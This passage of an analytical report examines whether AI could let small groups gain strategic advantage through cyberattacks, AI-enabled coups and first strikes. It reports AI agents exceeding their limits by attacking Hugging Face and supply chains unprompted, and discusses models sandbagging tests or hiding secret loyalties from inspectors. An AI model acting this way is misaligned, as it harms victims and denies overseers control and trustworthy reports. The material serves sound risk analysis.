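On 1 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated its own model, but an independent test soon supported the rating.

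AISI built a harder range called "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

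The new test still left out much of what a real attacker could face. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would stop the models from helping with an attack. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

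### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

By the time AISI published this result, criminals were already using agents on a large scale. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes a hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites, starting in late September. They broke into the sites of over 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker's instructions were less than 100 Chinese characters long, and the AI cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per break-in.

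The hacker's gains are less clear. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents had taken, and Deere said it had no sign that they had reached sensitive information. The hacker had also left the software that ran the agents exposed on the internet, which let Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watch the attacks as they happened.

A South Korean case allows a rough comparison of one group before and after it adopted AI agents. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that police arrested seven people suspected of hacking 90 organisations and stealing 8.2 million records over 13 months. According to the Taiwanese report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), the alleged ringleader used AI tools to break into 60 companies in 44 days. That leaves about 30 victims for the previous year, so the pace rose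 from two or three victims a month to about 40. Police said an attack on this scale would once have taken a whole hacking organisation.

The alleged ringleader had experience from working for a security company that paid him to carry out mock attacks. He may also have picked easier targets later. Still, police had begun arresting his accomplices in July, so he apparently sped up while losing people.

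The break-ins earned the group almost nothing. It demanded about $270,000 from 38 organisations, but Cybernews' *High risk, no reward* reports that only one paid, and it paid $226. The group had also recruited strangers online to phone its victims and pressure them. Agents made it much easier to get into networks, but they didn't get the victims to pay. A complaint from one victim had started the police investigation.

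The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five cyberattacks using AI agents that Switzerland confirmed were successful. Two of the four victims operated critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, but neither attack caused major disruption. Getting into an operator's network doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of its machinery.

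MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA has dealt with numerous incidents of this kind. CISA found that the new tools let attackers target more organisations more quickly, but don't change their methods or the flaws they look for. Some attacks have disrupted public services. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, lost some online services for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget. The outage matters to people who depend on those services, but it does not change what Britain could do in a war.

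### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Even a group of a few dozen people could not employ 700 human hackers, but it might be able to direct that many agents if it had enough computing power.

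The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. In a military crisis, a government may have to decide within hours whether a rival has attacked it. A group that planned such an attack would try to hide its role, so attribution could take much longer than nine days.

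### What Stuxnet and Viasat achieved

Stuxnet, a malicious program reportedly made by the United States and Israel, is the best-known cyberattack that destroyed equipment. It sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium, so the attack delayed the enrichment programme but gave no one lasting control over it.

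*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the security company Symantec, estimates that five to ten core developers could have written Stuxnet in about six months, not counting testers and managers. The rest of the operation was harder. The attackers needed detailed intelligence about the plant, and they reportedly tested the program on centrifuges of the same type. AI could help a small group write such a program, but the group would still have to learn how its target worked and get equipment to test the program on.

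Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat had a clearer military purpose. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers, including Ukraine's armed forces, to one of Viasat's satellites. The attack also spread well beyond Ukraine, cutting remote connections to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first said the attack caused a huge loss of communications. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the effect was smaller than people had assumed, because the military used satellites mainly as a backup. Terminals for Starlink, another satellite network, began to arrive within days. Russia failed to take Kyiv even though the attack worked on time.

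Russia at least had an army ready to exploit any confusion, just as Israel had aircraft ready when its hidden drones hit Iran's air defences. A small group acting alone would have caused the same outage but could not have used it to take territory.

### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) why cyberattacks often achieve less than people expect. In a covert cyber operation, attackers secretly make someone else's system do what they want. They want the operation to be fast, do a lot of damage, and stay under their control, but Maschmeyer argues that getting more of one usually means giving up some of the others.

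Attackers who hurry learn less about the target, so they are more likely to make mistakes or do little damage. The systems where an attack could cause the most harm are usually better protected and harder to understand, so reaching them takes longer and carries more risk of discovery. Controlling exactly what happens and when takes even more preparation.

Maschmeyer tested this on five major Russian operations against Ukraine and found that the trilemma limited the strategic value of all of them. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. They had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks, but the power was back within about six hours. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, did far more damage, more than $10 billion by a White House estimate. However, it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too, so the greater intensity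 came with a loss of control.

AI clearly makes attacks faster. *Google and FBI warn the public* (The Blaze, 2026) reports an FBI warning that attackers using ARTEX, a program that runs AI agents, can go from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Attackers could also use the time they save to prepare more carefully, which could make their attacks somewhat more intense or easier to control. To that extent, AI eases the trilemma between speed, intensity and control.

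But using AI agents may make an attack harder to control. Most of today's attack agents work fast and leave plenty of traces. Ireland's cybersecurity agency, quoted by Help Net Security, expects them to run into decoys that defenders set up to catch intruders. Agents may also attack things nobody asked them to attack. In simulations described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. These problems might not matter to a thief, but they would matter to a covert state unit that wants to disable one system at a particular hour.

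The effect on intensity is the hardest to judge. A model's completion of the "Cooling Tower" simulation suggests that agents can learn to attack industrial systems, and better models will probably do so more reliably. But a model can fail seven times out of ten in a simulation without anyone noticing, while its first failure on a real power grid might alert the operators.

### Many targets or the right targets

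Agents let a small group run many operations at once, which Maschmeyer's account of a single operation doesn't really cover. The hacker in the Reuters story got into roughly 8% of the sites the agents attacked. That rate is good for a thief, who can rob whichever companies are vulnerable, but less useful to a military attacker, who needs particular targets.

Suppose an attack on a country's air defences requires access to five particular networks at the same time. If agents have an independent 8% chance of getting into each network, their chance of getting into all five is about 3 in a million. At 50% each, it rises to about 3%, and at 90%, to 59%. A group could count on an attack like this only if its agents could get into defended military networks almost every time.

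An attacker's chances of success against different targets aren't independent if the targets rely on the same supplier or software. Viasat's customers all depended on one company's network, so a single operation disconnected tens of thousands of modems. A military that depended heavily on one type of autonomous weapon could have a similar problem if somebody learned to hack it. Exploiting shared weaknesses like these is the most plausible way for a few people to have a strategic effect through a cyberattack. A state can reduce the danger by keeping a backup that doesn't share the same weaknesses.

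### Defenders can use the same tools

Futurescot reports that the NCSC thinks frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers. The agency wants defenders to use agents too, some to search for weaknesses and others to contain intruders as soon as they get in. Defenders already use AI for slower work. Korean police used it to go through the evidence in the hacking group's case, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse what GTG-1002 had done.

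Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offer a reason to think that better tools will eventually favour defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), they argue that as both sides invest more, the advantage may go to the attacker at first and to the defender later. Flaws in software are a good example. Suppose a program has N flaws, the defender finds each one with probability d and fixes it, and the attacker finds each one with probability a. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds is:

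N × a × (1 − d)

If AI improves attackers and defenders equally at finding flaws, a program first becomes less safe and then much safer. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10% of them, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If both sides find 50%, the attacker has 25. At 90% the number falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1.

In this model, defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it. Real organisations take much longer, especially if they have to shut down a system to install an update. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports the NCSC's warning that AI will produce a surge of urgent updates. Attackers can study an update to see what it fixes and then look for organisations that have not installed it. Defenders may get a head start while developers restrict access to their best cyber models, but the head start helps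 only if defenders fix the flaws in that time.

People can also be too slow to stop an attack in progress. Roth observes in Help Net Security that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to switch off an important system still takes an hour. That delay may be acceptable if the attacker needs three hours, but some intrusions now go from first access to data theft in minutes. An organisation could let its software disconnect machines automatically, but an attacker could then cause a shutdown just by triggering an alert.

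Defenders can also limit the damage after an attack succeeds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it and remedying the harm afterwards. Its remedies for attacks on infrastructure include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. These remedies work even if the defender's AI is worse than the attacker's.

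After the attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched the electricity back on by hand. They could do this because the grid still had manual controls and people who knew how to use them. A more automated grid may have fewer of both, so equally skilled hackers could cause a longer outage.

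## Secretly building a military force with advanced AI

Most of the attackers described so far used AI that somebody else controlled. A few people at the top of an AI company or a government would start from a much stronger position, because they could decide what the world's best AI systems work on. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such a group, or even one person, could overthrow a government using AI far more capable than today's. In one of their scenarios, the group builds its own army before anyone can stop it.

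A coup is an illegal seizure of power over a state, usually by part of its army. The group's first target would therefore be its own government rather than a rival. If the group won, it would control everything the state owns, including any nuclear weapons.

### Soldiers and employees as a check

Anyone who wants an army has needed engineers to design the weapons, workers to make them, and soldiers to follow orders. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on these people, any of whom can refuse or report what they see. Recruiting and equipping a private army also takes a long time, so a government would normally notice one and shut it down long before it could fight the national army.

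AI could remove this check in stages. It would first have to surpass the best human experts at weapons research, planning and hacking. Forethought calculates that if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain, a company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Robots would then take over the physical work. If the company's leaders also kept the best systems to themselves, perhaps citing security, they could order weapons to be built without any employee being in a position to object or call a journalist.

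In 2018 Google's staff protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let its contract lapse. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) attributes such successes partly to the shortage of people with AI skills, which makes them hard to replace. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, but if an employer were building a private army, stopping the employer would be enough to end the project. However, AI that could do the employees' jobs would take away the bargaining power that helped the protest succeed.

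Employees might fail to object even if nobody replaced them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which staff at robotics companies gradually become more loyal to their employer than to their country. Those who disagree resign, leaving only the loyal ones. Resigning in protest also removes the people most likely to report wrongdoing later in real organisations.

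### Building an army or hacking one

In Forethought's illustrative case, a company's AI systems automate AI development, which speeds up progress. The systems then take over the company's other mental work, and later its physical work, until the company has no employees left. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which "neutralise" key military and government officials. The chief executive then declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

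In this scenario, the company hides only its decision to make weapons, which it carries out too fast for anyone to respond. Everyone can see the factories and robots, and the government is already worried enough to act. Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to start by secretly building an army. It expects a company to become dominant in industry first, while lawsuits and new laws take years to catch up. A head of state or senior officer could instead misuse the rules for buying weapons to build up a personal guard.

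In Forethought's hacking scenario, a government has put AI development under central control and replaced many soldiers with robots. Only the president and a few senior officials can use the most advanced hacking systems. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks a wide range of military robots at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. He needs no factories because he takes over robots the military already has.

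A group that hacked military robots would leave far fewer detectable signs than one that built its own, but it could not begin until the state had built a robot army. It would also have to take over many systems at once. As with an attack on several military networks, this is realistic mainly if the systems share a weakness. Forethought thinks shared weaknesses are likely, because a single leading AI project might design most of the robots and reuse its software.

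Forethought describes two further ways to turn a state's own robots against it. Designers could openly program the robots to obey one leader, or give them a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, and that foreign enemies, the companies that build the armies, or people already in office could plot them.

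### What would have to be true first

A secret military build-up requires AI that is better than human experts, factories that run without people, exclusive access to the best systems, and a large lead over everyone else. In late 2026, none of these fully exists.

Software is the field in which AI comes closest to supplying the expertise a secret force would need. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run it completed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half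 of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human help.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in an independent test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. So companies still need human researchers, though probably fewer for each piece of work than a year ago.

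Automated manufacturing is much further away. Factory robots mostly repeat a narrow set of tasks, and people install, supply and repair them. No company is publicly known to make complex machines from raw materials without workers. Forethought cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour in early 2025 and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. But it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

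Even very good robots would take time to multiply. A company with 1,000 robots that can build more of themselves would need about ten doublings to reach a million. That would take five years if the number doubled every six months, which gives a government plenty of time to react, but only ten months if it doubled every month. Forethought's scenario therefore depends on how fast robots can build factories as well as on how clever the AI is.

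Some exclusive access to advanced AI already exists. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by a model that nobody outside the company could use. It also restricted GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Forethought predicted that companies would restrict dangerous abilities in this way. But its scenario requires a handful of leaders to have access to capabilities that their own researchers don't, and there is no public evidence of that.

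No company has a large lead among released models either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a score of 58 in late September 2026. Three weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model had tied for first with 53. Unreleased models could be further apart.

A small lead might quickly become a large one if AI could do all AI research. Forethought reports Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in four months. In that case, a company four months ahead could have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. But a rival that automated its research a few weeks later would speed up too. Forethought also acknowledges that rivals could steal a model or catch up cheaply, and that the number of groups training models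 near the frontier had recently grown.

### What outsiders could notice

Robots would make the plan easier to keep secret because fewer people would need to know about it. In the leak model from the section on warning, if each person involved is disciplined and has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan in any month, a thousand employees would have almost no chance of keeping it secret for a year, while five insiders with a robot workforce would have about a 94% chance.

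But robots don't stop outsiders from noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that there is also a 20% chance each month that an outsider finds the factory and realises it makes weapons. The insiders' chance of keeping the project secret for a year then falls to about 6%. If they finish in three months, it is about 50%.

Satellites would easily find a large factory but might not reveal its purpose. Syria hid a nuclear reactor from satellites inside a plain building near the Euphrates. Photographs taken inside, which Israel reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, helped identify the reactor, and Israel bombed the building in September 2007. A robot factory would have fewer people inside to take photographs, but spies could break into the computers its machines depend on.

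Energy use has the same limits as evidence. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the power capacity of the largest AI data centre at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can hide such a site, but an AI company has an ordinary reason to own one, and its electricity use doesn't show whether it is designing medicines or weapons there. A company could hide military work among its ordinary business, much as Ukraine hid drones among ordinary freight to move them across Russia.

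Suppliers are harder to avoid. Even a company without employees would have to buy materials, machine parts and computer chips from other firms, and those firms' staff could talk to one another and to the police. The company could make more of these things itself, but then it would need mines and refineries, which are even harder to hide. But many parts of a military drone are also used in civilian ones, so a robotics company's orders might not look suspicious.

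CSIS estimated that Ukraine's drones cost $600 to $1,000 each. At that price, 10,000 drones would cost at most $10 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Such a force might kill many officials, but patrolling a capital for weeks would be much harder, because small drones run out of power in well under an hour. They would need charging stations, repairs and replacements, all in places that whatever remained of the army could attack.

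Auditors could look for evidence inside the company, such as an unexplained project using large amounts of computing power. Forethought worries that the auditors' AI would be weaker than the company's, and that a model could deliberately do badly in tests to hide its abilities. When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, American companies didn't have to tell the public what their internal models could do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are useful only if the companies write them honestly. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and auditors might also face deliberate deception.

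Rival intelligence services have more freedom than auditors and a strong reason to look. The weak security that Brundage described could let a state discover a secret weapons project as well as steal a company's models. A large lead in AI might eventually let the company keep foreign spies out, but the company would need that protection before it started building. A rival that discovered the plot would still have to convince the threatened government. Officials might easily dismiss the warning as disinformation, especially if their own armed forces depended on the accused company.

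An army that stays completely hidden until it attacks therefore seems unlikely. It is easier to imagine a company openly building robots and factories while hiding only its intentions. The government would then have plenty of information but would have to decide what it meant, as Israeli officers did with the Hamas battle plan.

### How much of an army a coup needs

Forethought argues that plotters don't need to control a whole army, because a few battalions have been enough to seize power when other forces didn't intervene. It gives three examples: 150 soldiers in Gabon in 1963, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The Gabonese case dates from 1964, not 1963, and is a poor example of success, because French troops put President Léon M'Ba back in office within about two days.

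The three examples also leave out failed attempts, so they show that a tiny force can win but not how often it does. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The dataset behind this figure, by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, contains about as many failed ones.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority can win. Soldiers generally don't want to fight one another, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters may capture a radio station and announce that the army has already changed sides. If nobody contradicts them, each unit may assume that the others have joined the coup, even if most soldiers privately oppose it.

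Public statements can also defeat a coup. In February 1981 about 200 Spanish civil guards took the members of parliament hostage, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. That night King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and rejected the coup. Other commanders stayed loyal, and the civil guards surrendered the next day.

A company's robot army doesn't fit this history well. Soldiers may hesitate to fire on other soldiers, but they would easily recognise a company's drones as an enemy. The company couldn't easily claim that the generals supported it, so it would have to defeat the army or remove its leaders before they could give orders. A president who hacked the state's robots would be closer to the historical cases, because people would see familiar forces obeying the head of state and might not know whether the orders were legal.

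Davidson suggests that if 10% of military robots were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. That is plausible, but robots wouldn't stand aside for the reasons people do, since they need not be built to fear backing the loser. If their designers had programmed them to defend the elected government, an announcement on the radio might have no effect. We can therefore learn less from the history of coups about an automated army than about a human one.

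### Objections and replies

Filan asks why arms manufacturers, which already make fighter aircraft, have never used them to seize power. Davidson answers that they would need trained soldiers to operate the weapons, and that several companies supply any large army, so those companies would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and one dominant AI company could replace the many suppliers. This answer is good if both changes happen, but in late 2026 armies still depend on soldiers, and several companies compete to build the best AI.

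Filan also doubts that a company could organise a coup without its employees telling anyone. Davidson, speaking to AXRP, agrees that an attempt would backfire while the company still employed people. He adds that a second company with equally good AI could check the first one's systems for secret loyalties. So the danger comes mainly after a company has replaced its staff with AI and its AI is well ahead of its competitors'. Outsiders would find either condition hard to miss.

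Filan also objects that a chief executive should be afraid of his own robots, because an AI that can hide its loyalty from the rest of the world might be hiding something from him too. Davidson isn't convinced, because the company could have private tests that it had never taught the AI to pass, though he concedes that a company worried about this would hesitate to put its AI in charge of weapons. The Hugging Face attack should make that worry more serious, since hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered.

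Davidson doubts that a company could control a whole military through AI it had sold or helped to design. An automated force would have hundreds of AI systems running different kinds of equipment, and military engineers would inspect them for hidden flaws. Keeping secret control of all of them might be technically impossible. This is mainly a problem for plotters who want to take over a state's forces, and a company that built its own army would avoid it.

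Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, makes a more basic objection to such predictions. He argues that AI can help with observation, prediction and action in war, but that judgment about goals and values remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age, so automated warfare depends even more on people. He puts the chance that AI will exceed people in every area by 2030, or even 2041, at approximately zero.

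Lindsay's argument doesn't fully rebut Forethought's, because a coup leader would supply the goals himself. Forethought also assumes only that AI is better than experts at the work needed to seize power, not at everything. But Lindsay may be right that war calls for human judgment far more often than designing a weapon does. If a robot army needed hundreds of officers to interpret confusing situations, those officers could refuse orders, as soldiers can now. AI agents have carried out cyberattacks for hours with only a few human decisions, but this is weak evidence against Lindsay because a computer network is much simpler than a city whose inhabitants are resisting.

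Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher because either a company or the government could attempt a coup. The estimate covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, including one in which a president openly makes military robots loyal to himself. A coup from newly built automated factories should be much less likely than the overall figure, because it is only one of these kinds and, Davidson says, relies on the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence.

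## Whether a successful attack gives a lasting strategic advantage

A successful coup gives the plotters control of a state. Most other attacks leave the victim's government and armed forces largely intact and give them a strong reason to retaliate. An attacker can achieve complete surprise, destroy its targets, and still be worse off within a year. Japan, for example, lost four aircraft carriers at Midway six months after Pearl Harbor and never regained the initiative.

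### What an attacker needs afterwards

To gain a lasting advantage, an attacker has to survive the victim's retaliation, exploit the confusion while it lasts, and hold what it wins. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 changed American policy for two decades, but al-Qaeda lost its base in Afghanistan within about three months, had no forces that could take advantage of the shock, and never reached a stronger position than it had before the attacks.

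Small groups do sometimes gain a lasting advantage from an attack. In October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into the US Marine barracks in Beirut and killed 241 American servicemen. The United States pulled its Marines out of the city about four months later. The attackers probably belonged to the network that became Hezbollah, which grew with Iran's help into one of the strongest forces in Lebanon. They gained because the United States had little at stake in Lebanon and could leave, which it could not do when New York was attacked. Even with AI, how much the victim cares about what the attacker wants matters at least as much as how well the attack goes.

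The three kinds of group face these conditions differently:

| Group | Surviving retaliation | Exploiting the confusion | Holding the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state group | Members can scatter, but the group usually loses any territory it has | It rarely has forces to follow up with | Possible mainly if the victim gives up |
| Covert state unit | The unit may escape, but the state behind it can't | Possible if the state's armed forces are ready | Depends on the state's army and nuclear deterrent |
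| Insiders at an AI company or in government | They are within reach of their own country's police and army | Possible if they already control enough AI systems or weapons | They have to govern a country and deter its rivals |

A covert state unit has the best chance of meeting all three conditions, but meeting the second makes secrecy harder. The aircraft that followed Israel's hidden drones into Iran needed crews, fuel, weapons and lists of targets. A government can't have an air force ready to follow up an attack without telling many more people about it, and the operation then loses a small group's advantage in keeping secrets.

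Insiders who seized a nuclear-armed state would still face foreign rivals with their own deterrents, and they might struggle to hold power at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that even if the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate all the others, it isn't clear that the state would remain stable internally.

### Strikes on leaders

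One person with a gun can kill a head of government, so assassination is the way for a small group to seek a strategic effect that takes the fewest resources. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which only 59 killed the leader. Luck often decides whether a bullet hits, so they could compare countries where an attempt succeeded with similar countries where one failed.

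Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, but found no such difference for democratic leaders. They also found weaker evidence that assassinations made small conflicts worse and helped to end intense ones.

An assassination therefore changes most where one person holds most of the power, but the killer can't choose what comes next. Yigal Amir, who shot the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin dead in November 1995 to stop his peace process with the Palestinians, came unusually close to getting the outcome he wanted. Benjamin Netanyahu, who opposed the process, narrowly won the election the following May, though Hamas bombings shortly before the vote probably helped him too.

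Researchers disagree more about armed groups. In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston examined 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders and found that governments were more likely to win when the attempt succeeded than when it failed. Bryan Price studied 207 terrorist groups and found that those that lost their leaders were more likely to collapse, though the effect faded as groups got older. But a 2009 study by Jenna Jordan found that large, old and religious groups usually survived the loss of their leaders.

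The researchers disagree partly because they compared different things. Governments put most effort into hunting the leaders of groups that are hard to destroy. If those groups outlast the ones that governments left alone, that may be weak evidence about whether the strikes helped. Johnston largely avoids this problem by comparing strikes that hit their targets with strikes that missed, so his result deserves more weight for insurgencies.

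A state is more like Jordan's large, old organisations because it has deputies and rules of succession. Within a day of Israel's first strikes in June 2025, Iran named successors to the most senior commanders killed. Israel killed one of the replacements four days later, but Iran kept firing missiles until the ceasefire.

Finding leaders in wartime is also difficult. Human Rights Watch counted 50 American air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion, and none killed its target. AI might improve on that record by searching more intelligence, but somebody has to collect it first. A small group could more easily reach a leader at a public event in peacetime, but it would then have no army ready to exploit the death.

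Killing the leaders of a nuclear state would prevent retaliation only if nobody else could order it. Governments have therefore delegated command. Each British prime minister writes a letter telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him. A North Korean law of 2022 calls for an immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. As a precedent for automating such decisions, Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles after the leadership had died.

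A strike on the leaders of a state with these arrangements could make retaliation more likely, because it would remove the people who could call off the retaliation or agree to surrender. But delegation also endangers the defender, because it increases the number of people or machines that could start a nuclear war by mistake. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, so fear of such a strike could do harm even if nobody attempted one.

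### Why nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle

A state with a second-strike capability can devastate its attacker after losing almost everything else. Some of its missiles are in silos, which an attacker can find but has to hit very precisely. Others may be on trucks or submarines that keep moving. Britain has kept at least one armed submarine on patrol at all times since 1969, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

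The attacker has to destroy nearly all of these weapons at about the same time. Suppose a country has five armed submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each. At least one would survive about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). To cut that risk to 1%, the attacker would need a 99.8% chance against each submarine. The chances might not be independent, though, because a single breakthrough in finding submarines could expose all five. This is why some people worry about AI here.

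North Korea shows how much protection even a modest nuclear force can give. James Fearon notes in the Perry World House volume that the country has less than half of South Korea's population, about 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power. North Korea's weapons now make an invasion extremely risky, and it has kept them despite American superiority in almost every other respect.

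Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the bid, and may outbid its opponent if it cares more about the outcome. Better drones or hackers would give an attacker much less advantage in a nuclear crisis than in a war without nuclear weapons.

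How effective a first strike must be depends on how much retaliation the attacker is willing to suffer. Patell and Guest write in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a decisive strategic advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation below the level the attacker finds unacceptable. A government unwilling to lose a single city would need a nearly perfect attack, while a more ruthless government might accept a less effective one.

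### The case that an AI lead could weaken deterrence

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. The attacker would need to find hidden weapons, destroy them quickly, and shoot down whatever survived. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do so much of the design and engineering that the leading country's military hardware would cost about a tenth as much.

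The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side has to spend to cancel out a weapon with what the other side paid for it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence costs ten times as much as attack. In Pimpale's example, AI reduces the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, so defence becomes the cheaper option. That is a hundredfold reduction, however, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same.

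Even a tenfold reduction in cost may be optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spent 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration, sales and legal work. If AI did all of this work for free, the companies would still have 31–51% of their original costs, so rockets would be two or three times cheaper. To reach a tenth of the original cost, they would also have to cut spending on production and parts by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale expects large savings there, because much of the price of a specialised part pays for engineering and testing, but these savings are less certain.

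Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a country would need two to five years to reach this point after gaining a large enough lead in AI. He calls his analysis qualitative, partly because much of the relevant information is secret. He thinks only the United States and China could plausibly try.

The leader would also have to stay ahead for the whole period. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, which is much shorter than two years. He thinks one country may eventually pull further ahead, as AI speeds up AI development and governments guard their secrets more closely.

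Pimpale writes that the United States briefly had the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that many Americans believed in the 1980s that it was close to having it again. The United States didn't attack either time, and its superiority never gave it lasting control. The Soviet Union ended the first period by building more missiles and submarines.

### Fearon's objection

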